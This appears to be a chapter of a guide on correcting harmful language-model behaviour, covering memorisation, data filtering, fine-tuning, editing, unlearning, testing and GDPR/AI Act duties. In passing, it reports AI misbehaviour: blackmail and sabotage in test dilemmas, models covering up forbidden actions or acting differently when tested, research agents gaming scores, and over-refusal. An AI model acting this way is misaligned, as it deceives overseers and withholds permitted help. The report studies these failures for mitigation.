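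Next, they removed those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the same prompts. The new model no longer produced the removed addresses, but it produced others that the first one had not. It took four rounds before the prompts revealed no more addresses, and different prompts might still have revealed some. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance variation between training runs did not explain the result, because five models retrained on the full data revealed fewer new addresses.

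The newly exposed addresses were probably close to being memorised from the start, since they were already more predictable to the first model than the addresses that never appeared. Removing the most strongly memorised addresses seems to have exposed the next most strongly memorised ones.

Adding data also carried a risk. A model fine-tuned on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, while one fine-tuned on all of them revealed 283. In 41 of 45 comparisons, addresses from the smaller sets became easier to extract as the data grew. This matters for services that add conversations from newly consenting users to their training data.

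The model produced some addresses only after later training on similar ones. The researchers found 177 such cases, and removing later text that contained the same names eliminated all but 10. This complicates Wei and colleagues' recommendation to place sensitive text early in training so that the model forgets it, because later text can make the model recall it.

The experiments covered only email addresses and fairly small models, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. Developers can still guard against it by testing the model for other people's data, as well as the deleted data, after each removal. Borkar and colleagues note that developers may process removal requests in batches because retraining is expensive, so someone who asks for deletion may have to wait for the next batch.

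### What cleaning removes by mistake

Even a low error rate can remove many harmless documents from a large dataset. If a filter wrongly removed 1% of the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo's training data, it would discard about 32 million harmless ones, and some groups would lose more than others.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested four pretraining filters on sentences from the web. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a widely used list of sexual terms caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs caught a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Two students who reviewed a sample would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged, although the sample deliberately included many disputed cases. The filters could delete a film review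 that mentions a drag queen, and they could keep a page with someone's home address because none of them was designed to detect private information.

A toxicity model that gives African American English higher scores than standard English, as in the tests described earlier, would also remove more of that dialect from the training data. A model trained on the filtered data would have fewer examples of the dialect to learn from and might serve its speakers worse. A developer can check for this by comparing the share of text that a filter removes from each dialect, language and subject.

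Removing hateful text from training data can also make a model worse at recognising it. If a tenant asks whether an insult in a neighbour's note is racist, the model needs to know what the insult means. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues consider filtering less effective against toxic language than against specific knowledge, and note that some "bad data" may help safety. A developer can keep some hateful text and label it as hateful.

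Deleting low-quality text may not be worthwhile either. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large enough models perform well despite junk text in their training data and can learn something useful from it. This doesn't justify keeping private details, because a model that performs well may still memorise a home address from the junk. For harmless duplicates, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes SoftDedup, which gives repeated text less weight in training instead of deleting it.

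## Changing the model and testing the change

When a fault lies in the weights, a lasting fix has to change them. If a rollback would not help and retraining from scratch on cleaned data would cost too much, developers usually train the existing model a little further or adjust some of its weights directly. Deployers with access to fine-tuning can do some of this themselves.

### Fine-tuning on corrected replies

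Suppose a developer confirms that its model writes curtly to tenants with foreign names. Staff collect the curt replies, rewrite each one as it should have been, and train the model on the results. For a request *x* and a corrected reply with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training lowers the loss

*L* = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Each *p* is the probability the model gives to the next token of the corrected reply. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, so training to reduce the loss makes the corrected wording more likely. The method suits harms for which someone can write the right answer, such as an insulting tone or the needless mention of a tenant's illness.

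The formula has no term for the model's other behavior. Developers can add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the changed model's token probabilities differ from the original model's. This penalty discourages changes to ordinary replies.

A KL term can also be used to correct a fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for ways to repair ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy. In a case study on one model, when the agents could build their own training data, ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Adding a KL term with the model's own answers as the target raised this to 18.7%. For example, when a user insists on a wrong belief, the target can be the model's answer to a neutral question.

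A developer could try the same with names, using the model's reply to Emily as the target for its reply to Fatima. This would make the two replies more alike but not necessarily better, because if the model is also curt to Emily, it would learn to stay curt to Fatima.

### Preference training

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, one better and one worse. It suits harms that are easier to recognise by comparison than to correct by hand, such as stories that keep making the surgeon a man. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Let *r*(better) be the probability of the better reply under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and *r*(worse) the same ratio for the worse reply. The loss is

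*L* = −log σ(β × [log *r*(better) − log *r*(worse)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. At the start, both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the better reply ten times as likely as before and the worse one a tenth as likely, with β set to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.49.

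The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so it can fall even if the better reply becomes less likely, as long as the worse reply's probability falls by a larger factor. The model may then write a reply that was not in the pair, so a developer has to check what it now writes.

The result also depends on who or what chose the better reply. User ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, and a reward model can be just as unreliable in situations it was not built for. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's preference model to select training examples of good conduct in ethical dilemmas. This worked even worse than using a language model judge, and they believe the preference model was a poor guide to proper behaviour in that setting.

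### Editing a stored fact

Model editing changes a small set of weights to replace one statement with another. One method, ROME, treats a weight matrix *W* inside the model as a lookup table. When the model reads about a subject, earlier layers produce a list of numbers *k*, and the matrix turns it into another list, *Wk*, that influences the answer. The editor finds a list *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer, then chooses a new matrix *W*′ that makes

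‖*W*′*K* − *WK*‖² as small as possible, while *W*′*k*\* = *v*\*

Here *k*\* stands for the edited subject and *K* for a large sample of other subjects. The equation on the right installs the new fact, and the expression on the left keeps the matrix's output for other subjects nearly unchanged. A short calculation gives the solution, so an edit can take seconds or minutes.

Editing suits a single wrong or outdated statement with a known replacement, such as a housing association's old emergency number. It does not suit curtness, which has no single subject. It also does not suit an invented claim that a named teacher has diabetes, because the developer would have to supply another statement about her health. Replacing a memorised private phone number with a made-up one could direct callers to a stranger.

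The lookup-table picture is also a simplification. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) draws on companion research in which the model's facts were spread over many neurons, so a model edited in one place may still produce the old answer through other neurons.

### Unlearning

Unlearning needs a forget set, which contains the text the model should no longer reproduce, and a retain set of text it should still handle well. Training lowers the sum of two terms:

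*L* = *L*(forget) + λ × *L*(retain)

In the simplest version, the forget term is the log probability of the forget set, so lowering it makes that text less likely. The retain term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The forget term has no lower limit, because a probability can always get closer to zero. Training can therefore continue until the model writes nonsense if λ is too small, while too large a λ leaves the private text in the model. Some methods weaken the forget term once the text becomes unlikely, and others scramble the model's internal activations whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

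Unlearning is meant for memorised passages, such as a person's phone number or a company's price list. Staff have to know which passages to remove (the "forget set"), and they must handle the private text again to do so. A prejudice spread over millions of documents has no obvious forget set.

### What remains after unlearning

A model that no longer produces a phone number may still contain it. One way to check is to train the model briefly on related material and see whether the information returns. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about others that could not be guessed from them. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. This training did not include those answers, so they must still have been in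 the weights.

Compressing a model can have a similar effect. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so the model needs less memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) studied unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness. On average, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

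The retain term helps explain this, because it keeps changes to the weights small. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.5, so compression erases the change.

Later results also favour removing data before training. In the 2025 filtering experiments on biological weapons, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge more than ten times as well as models treated with existing post-training methods.

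In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity material. They compared individual neurons before and after unlearning to see how each method had lowered the models' test scores and whether the facts remained. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the unlearning generalised, it seemed to work like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Here, the subject of cybersecurity would trigger wrong answers.

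These studies mostly concern subject knowledge, which a model learns from many documents. A nine-digit number that appeared twice in the training data may or may not be easier to remove, so a developer has to test that case separately. The ranking test described earlier, which compares the real number with 9,999 invented ones, also works here. After successful unlearning, the real number should usually rank near the middle. If it ranks last, training has pushed it down so far that the low rank is a clue to which number is real.

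Hidden information can return even if nobody attacks the model. A deployer might restore the fault by accident when quantising the model to run on cheaper computers or fine-tuning it on the deployer's own letters. The developer should therefore repeat the tests on every compressed version it releases, and deployers should repeat them after their own changes. Until then, an output filter for the exact number remains a sensible second safeguard.

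### Side effects on related facts and other harms

An edit can change one of a model's answers without changing others that depend on it. If a model learns that the association has moved to Mill Street, it should also change its answer about the nearest bus stop. Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested this with 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and found that prominent editing methods failed to make such changes consistently. Stating the new fact in the model's input worked better, so a deployer with an outdated address may gain more from correcting the system prompt or a retrieved document than from editing the model.

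A repair for one harm can make another worse. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared 32 repaired models with their originals on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. The repairs included preference training, unlearning, model editing and differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example. Of 166 comparisons on harms that the repair had not targeted, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change, mostly for the worse.

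Chance alone would produce only about eight. In four cases, the researchers also fine-tuned models on harmless data for a similar number of steps, and this did not reproduce the damage. Some risks more than doubled, but the size of that increase is easy to misread because it could mean a rise from 1% to 2.5% or from 30% to 65%.

Repairs aimed at bias mostly increased privacy risks, while repairs aimed at privacy had mixed effects on bias. A repaired model might look safer when testers asked directly for private data, yet reveal more when they tried harder to extract it. A developer that trains a model to treat Fatima and Emily alike should therefore repeat its extraction tests, even though it made no changes to the private data.

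Meng and colleagues traced part of the problem to neurons that affected the target harm and another harm in opposite directions. Freezing the weights connected to these neurons during the repair offset 35% to 196% of the added risk in five selected cases. A figure above 100% means the other risk ended lower than it started.

Repairs can also make a model less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The best method for each of the ten faults still lowered the instruction-following score, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults, including privacy violations. All ten passed because the test had only 200 prompts, so a drop counted only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Halving that threshold would take about four times as many prompts.

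Refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Chen and colleagues tested methods for defending against requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and also checked how many harmless requests the model still answered. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 28.6% for those that passed, so a developer who looked only at the safety score would have chosen a method that failed. With some of the failing methods, the model answered as few as 6% of harmless requests.

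### How far a correction carries over

A developer cannot train on every request that might trigger a fault, so the correction has to work on new ones too. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with invented dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Their study compares several kinds of corrective training in detail, but it does not cover biased or privacy-invading replies. Chen and colleagues covered social bias and privacy, though mostly in models with 2 to 7 billion weights. They measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed.

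| Corrective training | Encouraging result | Discouraging result |
|---|---|---|
| Examples much like the test dilemmas (Kutasov) | Misconduct fell from 22% to 15%, or to about 3% when the replies gave ethical reasons | No reduction in separate audits |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas (Kutasov) | Misconduct fell to about 1%, and the model did best in a broader audit | Fell only to 19% when nobody had improved the replies |
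| Documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs (Kutasov) | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | Nearly one run in five still ended in blackmail |
| Methods chosen on one benchmark for hidden instructions (Chen) | Closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark | Closed −11.9% and 2.0% on two others |
| Methods chosen on several benchmarks per fault (Chen) | Closed 60% of the gap for social bias and 57% for privacy, and beat the original model on an unseen benchmark for all ten faults | Worse at following instructions in all ten cases |

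The advice data contained only 3 million tokens of ordinary conversations in which a user asked for help with an ethical problem and the model explained what to do and why. Training on examples that resembled the test took about 85 million tokens to reach a similar score. The most important step in preparing the advice data was the last, in which a model reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the reply to fit it.

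Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only demonstrating the behaviour, and that doing both seems to work best. If this holds for bias, 10,000 courteous replies to tenants called Fatima would be a poor training set. A better one would include conversations, across many tasks, about why a landlord should treat people alike. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this, and their approach may have worked partly because the replies were better written.

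More varied training material also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to existing safety exercises, the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster during training, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. The improvements from training on documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs would last through extensive training on other tasks.

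The social bias test used a different task from those the agents had worked on, which were reference letters, professional biographies and racial stereotypes. The unseen benchmark used short scenes with two people and new occupations. The privacy test was closer to the agents' earlier work, because it covered a different regulation within a benchmark they had already used. In a separate trial, an AI agent prepared about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

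Some of the discouraging evidence also comes from Anthropic. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, but Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have engaged in notable unwanted behaviour, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

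The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues measured large improvements on a limited set of tests and warned that other situations might still produce harmful actions. For example, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas resembling the test and almost never used blackmail in it, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A good score on a test for the original fault is therefore weak evidence about anything else, and it can mislead if the developer trained on near-copies of the test.

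A correction can work less well when the model is given a different name. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Deployers often rename the assistant, so the housing association should test a repaired model under the name its tenants see.

### The test plan

Suppose the developer has retrained the model so that it no longer links Fatima's name with immigration. The association tests the new version in a copy of its service. It first removes its temporary repairs from the copy and restores the lettings guide and the eligibility line that triggered the demand for documents. Otherwise, the model could pass because of those repairs. Staff then send the model six kinds of request.

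| Requests | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original cases | Fatima's logged request about her boiler | The training did not repair the known fault |
| Paraphrases | "No hot water since Sunday", signed Fatima | The model learned the wording |
| Other languages | The same request in Arabic or Somali | The correction works only in some languages |
| Held-out cases | A tenant called Yusuf asks for a parking permit | The correction covers only boilers or only one name |
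| Harmless near-misses | A new applicant asks which immigration documents to bring | The model now avoids a subject it should discuss |
| Checks for other harms | Attempts to obtain a neighbour's arrears | The repair has weakened another safeguard |

Fatima's original request produced the demand in 46 of 200 replays, so another 200 after the change would easily show whether the known case has improved. Someone who has not seen the training examples should write the held-out cases, and the developer must not train on them. If it does, they become ordinary training data, and the association needs new ones.

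Near-misses should closely resemble the harmful cases. If the model has stopped discussing passports, testers will not find out by asking about bin collections. Fluent speakers should check the translated requests, because a clumsy translation can change the result for reasons unrelated to the fault.

To test for unequal treatment, staff need to compare responses to paired requests rather than count failures. The earlier example with 2,000 CVs measured the gap to within about 1.6 percentage points, so staff would need more pairs to rule out a one-point gap.

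The association should write down the pass marks before it sees the results. A rerun after a failure should use new requests or add its results to the earlier ones, because repeating a test can produce a good score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught their AI agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a better score.

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so the requests should look like ordinary messages from tenants. Reading the replies may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

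### The rule of three

Suppose the repaired model passes 3,000 held-out requests without a single failure. This does not mean that it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The largest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

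*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%, so a service that receives a million similar requests could still produce about 1,000 failures. Lowering the limit to ten failures in a million would take 300,000 trials without a failure.

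One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the limit for a test with no detected failures doubles to 0.2%.

The trials must also resemble the requests that users send. Replaying Fatima's message 3,000 times measures how often the model fails on that message, but not how often it fails on other requests, such as Yusuf's about a parking permit. If only 100 of the 3,000 requests were in Somali, the limit on the failure rate for Somali speakers is 3%, thirty times the overall limit.

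When a fault is rare, a test with no failures may not show that the repair worked. If the old model failed in 0.05% of cases, it would still have a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Staff should run the old and new versions on the same requests, including those most likely to trigger the fault, and compare how often each version fails.

### Staged release

Live requests are more varied than any test, so the next step is to expose the new version to them gradually. The association can start by running it on copies of real requests without showing anyone the replies. This puts no tenant at risk, but staff cannot learn from it how people would respond to the replies. Staff also need permission to use the requests this way.

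The new version then goes to a small share of users, while the rest keep the old one. These users are chosen at random because volunteers, or staff in one office, may ask different questions from most users. In the earlier example of a service with a million replies a day, a 1% release covers 10,000 replies. If the failure rate is 0.1%, about ten of them will be harmful each day.

The filter in that example flagged about 1.1% of all replies, or roughly 109 in 10,000. The daily count would usually vary between about 90 and 130 by chance alone. A jump to 160 on the new version, with no similar rise on the old one, would justify a pause. A sharp fall would also justify a pause if the new model was refusing more requests.

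The length of a trial depends on how quickly it collects data on small groups. If 5% of replies are in a second language, a 1% release produces only 500 of them a day, so reaching 3,000 takes six days. A developer who needs results sooner can give that group a larger share of the trial instead of moving on without the data.

Before the new version goes to more users, say from 1% to 10% and then to everyone, the case's owner compares it with the old version on harmful replies, refusals, complaints and the gaps between groups. The old version stays ready for a rollback throughout. The original cases, paraphrases and near-misses then become regression tests, which staff repeat whenever the model, the system prompt or the level of compression changes.

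## Legal duties to report and correct

A harmful reply can create a legal duty to tell an authority or the people affected, a duty to correct or delete the information, or both. If the housing association's assistant tells a neighbour about Amina's arrears, the association may have to report the disclosure, even though the figure is accurate and needs no correction. If a chatbot falsely tells a teacher that he has a criminal record, the company behind it may have to correct the claim, but it probably has no data breach to report because nobody else has seen the reply.

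### Who has to report, and by when

| | GDPR breach rule | EU AI Act, Article 73 | China's generative AI measures, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The organisation that decides how to use the data | The provider of a high-risk system | The provider of a public service |
| Trigger | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | A serious incident | Discovery of illegal content |
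| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in some cases | "Promptly" |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with a longer deadline under negotiation | Little practical effect before December 2027 | In force since August 2023 |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It places the duty to report on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The association is the controller for tenants' files, even if its assistant runs on another company's model. The United Kingdom kept the 72-hour limit for reporting when it left the EU.

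A personal data breach is a failure of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, takes "aware" to mean reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. Suppose Amina complains on Friday evening and staff find the reply in the log at 10 a.m. on Monday. The association then has until 10 a.m. on Thursday. It can send what it knows and add the rest later, so it does not have to find the faulty layer first. It must also tell Amina without undue delay if the breach is likely to put her at high risk.

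Staff can also cause a breach by entering personal data into a chatbot, regardless of its output. Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, wrote in its notice *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) that many organisations have reported employees entering citizens' data into public AI tools against internal rules. Most of these organisations had written guidelines and had made staff aware of them. The authority concluded that guidelines alone are often not enough. It now expects organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical barriers where possible and to check that they work, for example by logging AI use and inspecting samples.

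The EU may soon relax the breach rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that this position also includes longer deadlines and a review of which breaches need a notice, but that no obligation has changed yet. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, so the 72-hour deadline remains in force.

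Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The last category could include a recruitment assistant that rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin, since the Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use. An assistant that only books plumbers is probably not high-risk, so Article 73 would not cover even a serious fault in it.

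The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the outer limits:

- 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a violation that harms people in several member states.

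The provider may send an incomplete report first. An employer that only uses the recruitment assistant must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it informs the authorities, the provider must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Replaying requests in a copy of the service should be safe, but deleting lines from the live system prompt to see what happens might breach this rule. The provider should therefore save the exact model version and configuration before it changes anything.

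A law amending the AI Act has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for these systems were late. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, though the online copy of Article 73 still gives 2 August 2026 as its start date. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so providers will probably have little to report under it before those dates.

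The amendment also changes who receives some reports. If the same company or group of companies develops both the model and the high-risk system built on it, the report goes to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) makes exceptions for some systems, such as those for critical infrastructure. A firm that builds a recruitment assistant on another company's model will normally still report to a national authority. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* offers providers a draft form and worked examples.

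Under Article 14 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. A draft from April 2023 gave providers three months to train the model not to produce the content again, but the final version sets no fixed period. Illegal content includes the promotion of ethnic hatred and discrimination. It is less clear whether the article covers a pattern that shows only across many replies, such as curtness towards people with foreign names.

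The Chinese measures define a provider as anyone who uses the technology to offer a service, so a deployer may have to correct a model whose weights it cannot change. The words "such as" in the measures seem to allow other repairs, but the deployer may still need the developer's help.

The United States has no general federal deadline for reporting a harmful reply, though state and sector laws require notice of some data breaches. US authorities have relied on consumer-protection law. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported on a Federal Trade Commission investigation into possible violations by the two companies. In the same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Authorities can bring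 such cases even if a company met every reporting deadline, because the cases concern whether it misled or harmed consumers.

### Requests about training data

The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (rectification), to have their data deleted in certain cases (erasure), and to object to some uses of it. How these rights work depends on where the information is.

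| Place | What a person can request | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Correction or deletion, and exclusion from future training | Finding every mention of the person |
| Weights | Removal of memorised data | Authorities disagree on whether weights contain personal data, and retraining is expensive |
| Retrieved documents | Correction or deletion of the document | Finding out who controls it |
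| Outputs | An end to false or unlawful statements | Filters miss some versions of the statement |

In June 2023, a ChatGPT user asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used for training. Unsatisfied with the reply, the user complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that its training data does not link text to identities and has no index for finding individuals. OpenAI said it could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of a person.

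OpenAI found no copy of the user's email address. It promised to filter the user's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. OpenAI gave this answer in November 2024, more than 16 months after the original request. The Irish authority closed the case because the user raised no further objection, so it did not rule on whether such a search is enough.

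Searching a huge training set is technically possible, as OLMoTrace shows. But a search for a common name would also return text about other people, and any search by name would miss passages that describe someone without naming them.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, accepts some of these limits. According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), a developer that has no need to identify people in its training data does not have to retain identifying details just to answer requests. The person making a request can instead supply extra information, such as a username or the addresses of web pages that mention them. The developer may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts. It must also pass corrections and deletions on to recipients of the dataset, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

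Some critics consider rights over training data largely pointless. Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University, makes this case in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Regulators tell developers to anonymise training data as far as possible, but also to answer requests from people whose data it includes. Keeping records that make individuals traceable would undo some of the anonymisation. Opt-out lists would put the burden on individuals, and those who never heard of the lists would lose protection.

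Moerel also argues that deletion may not help the person who asked for it. It leaves existing models unchanged, and a new model may still produce the same claim from other text. Moerel therefore proposes that developers anonymise data about private individuals before training, and block harmful outputs on request. The proposal draws on EU case law on search engines, which have to assess sensitive information about a person when that person asks, rather than before they index a page.

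This argument is strongest for existing models, because deletion can make a difference for future ones, as the deduplication studies showed. A developer that publishes its weights also cannot block the outputs of other people's copies.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* argues that a model's weights do not contain personal data. If that is right, the developer only has to deal with the training data and the outputs, rather than with requests to remove personal data from the model itself.

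The first reason is how models store information. A tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", tokens that also appear in many unrelated words. The model's weights record how likely tokens are to follow one another, which the Hamburg authority regards as a pattern of language rather than information about Mia Müller. The authority contrasts this with data that the EU's highest court has treated as personal, such as exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which refer to a particular person or thing.

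The second reason is the effort of extraction. Under the court's case law, information is personal only if someone can identify the person legally and without disproportionate effort. The Hamburg authority argues that extracting training text usually takes a targeted attack, and that checking the result requires access to the training data. It cites the study by Nasr and colleagues, in which 25 million queries cost $200. But that figure excludes the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

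The argument about tokens is not fully convincing. A text file also consists of numbers that stand for letters, yet it can contain personal data because a reader can recover the text. The Hamburg authority replies that no key can restore a model's complete training data. This is true, but the loss of most other text does little to help someone whose phone number a stranger can extract. People can also check some outputs without the training data, because they know their own phone numbers.

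CNIL (2025) summarises a December 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board as a reminder that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data because they can memorise it. The Board wants authorities to assess each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, whether through an attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant. Experiments on memorisation support assessing models separately, since the amount a model memorises depends on its size, its training data and how many copies of a text that data contains.

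The two positions also differ for deployers. The Hamburg authority holds that a developer's unlawful use of data in training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model. The Board thinks it can make that use unlawful, unless the model is anonymous, so it expects deployers to make appropriate checks before adopting a model.

In practice, the two approaches overlap considerably. The Hamburg authority still tells deployers to correct false outputs, answer requests about them and use filters to prevent extraction. The dispute matters most when a filter already blocks a false statement but the person it describes also wants the model changed.

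The European Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, now under negotiation, could have shifted this debate. But White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition.

### The French guidance of January 2026

CNIL follows the Board's view but accepts that changing a model can cost too much. If a woman asks a developer to remove her phone number from its language model, the developer should first tell her whether it takes her request to cover the training data, the model or both. Deleting the number from the data may not change the model she has been using.

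The developer then has to find out where the number came from. If it came from a web search or a document store, the request should go to whoever controls that source. Otherwise, CNIL recommends querying the model with a prepared list of prompts and with any that the woman says reveal her number. For example, the developer can enter the start of a web page about her and see whether the model completes it, which may take hundreds of attempts.

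If the model has memorised the number, the developer must confirm this to her. If she has asked for a copy of her data, the developer should also include examples of the outputs. If the tests find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends telling her that the model may still have memorised the number.

The developer next weighs the sensitivity of the data and the possible harm against the cost and feasibility of a repair. In one CNIL example, a public figure asks to be removed from a large model that correctly describes the role of such people and would be very expensive to retrain. The developer may in principle refuse. In another, a model trained on insurance cases reveals the financial settlement of one person's claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution, even though the person never objected to the use of the data for training.

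CNIL gives no threshold for the many cases in between, such as a private person's phone number in a very large model. It does count harm from invented claims, such as false output that someone committed a crime or has died. It also warns that if methods such as unlearning improve, developers may have to grant requests that they can refuse today.

CNIL considers retraining on corrected data the most effective fix. A developer can handle several requests in one retraining, but it normally has to respond to each within a month. It can extend the deadline by two months for complex or numerous requests if it tells the person. For a request received on 1 March, the deadlines would be 1 April and 1 June. If the next retraining is in September, the developer can use a filter until then.

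The developer then has to supply the new version to its customers and, if necessary, require them by contract to use up-to-date versions. Rolling back to the old model would restore the deleted data, so the filter should stay available even after retraining.

If retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the outputs. The developer has to show that the filter is effective and that users cannot circumvent it. Few, if any, of the filters described earlier would meet that standard if an authority applied it literally.

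CNIL prefers general rules to a list of people who have made requests. A general rule might use named-entity recognition to replace personal details in replies with placeholders wherever the service has no reason to provide those details. This also protects people who never made a request. A list contains sensitive information, and the model's replies can reveal who is on it. If a model discusses every teacher at a school except one, a user can guess that this teacher objected. CNIL therefore tells developers who use a list to secure it and to test whether it makes such guesses easier.

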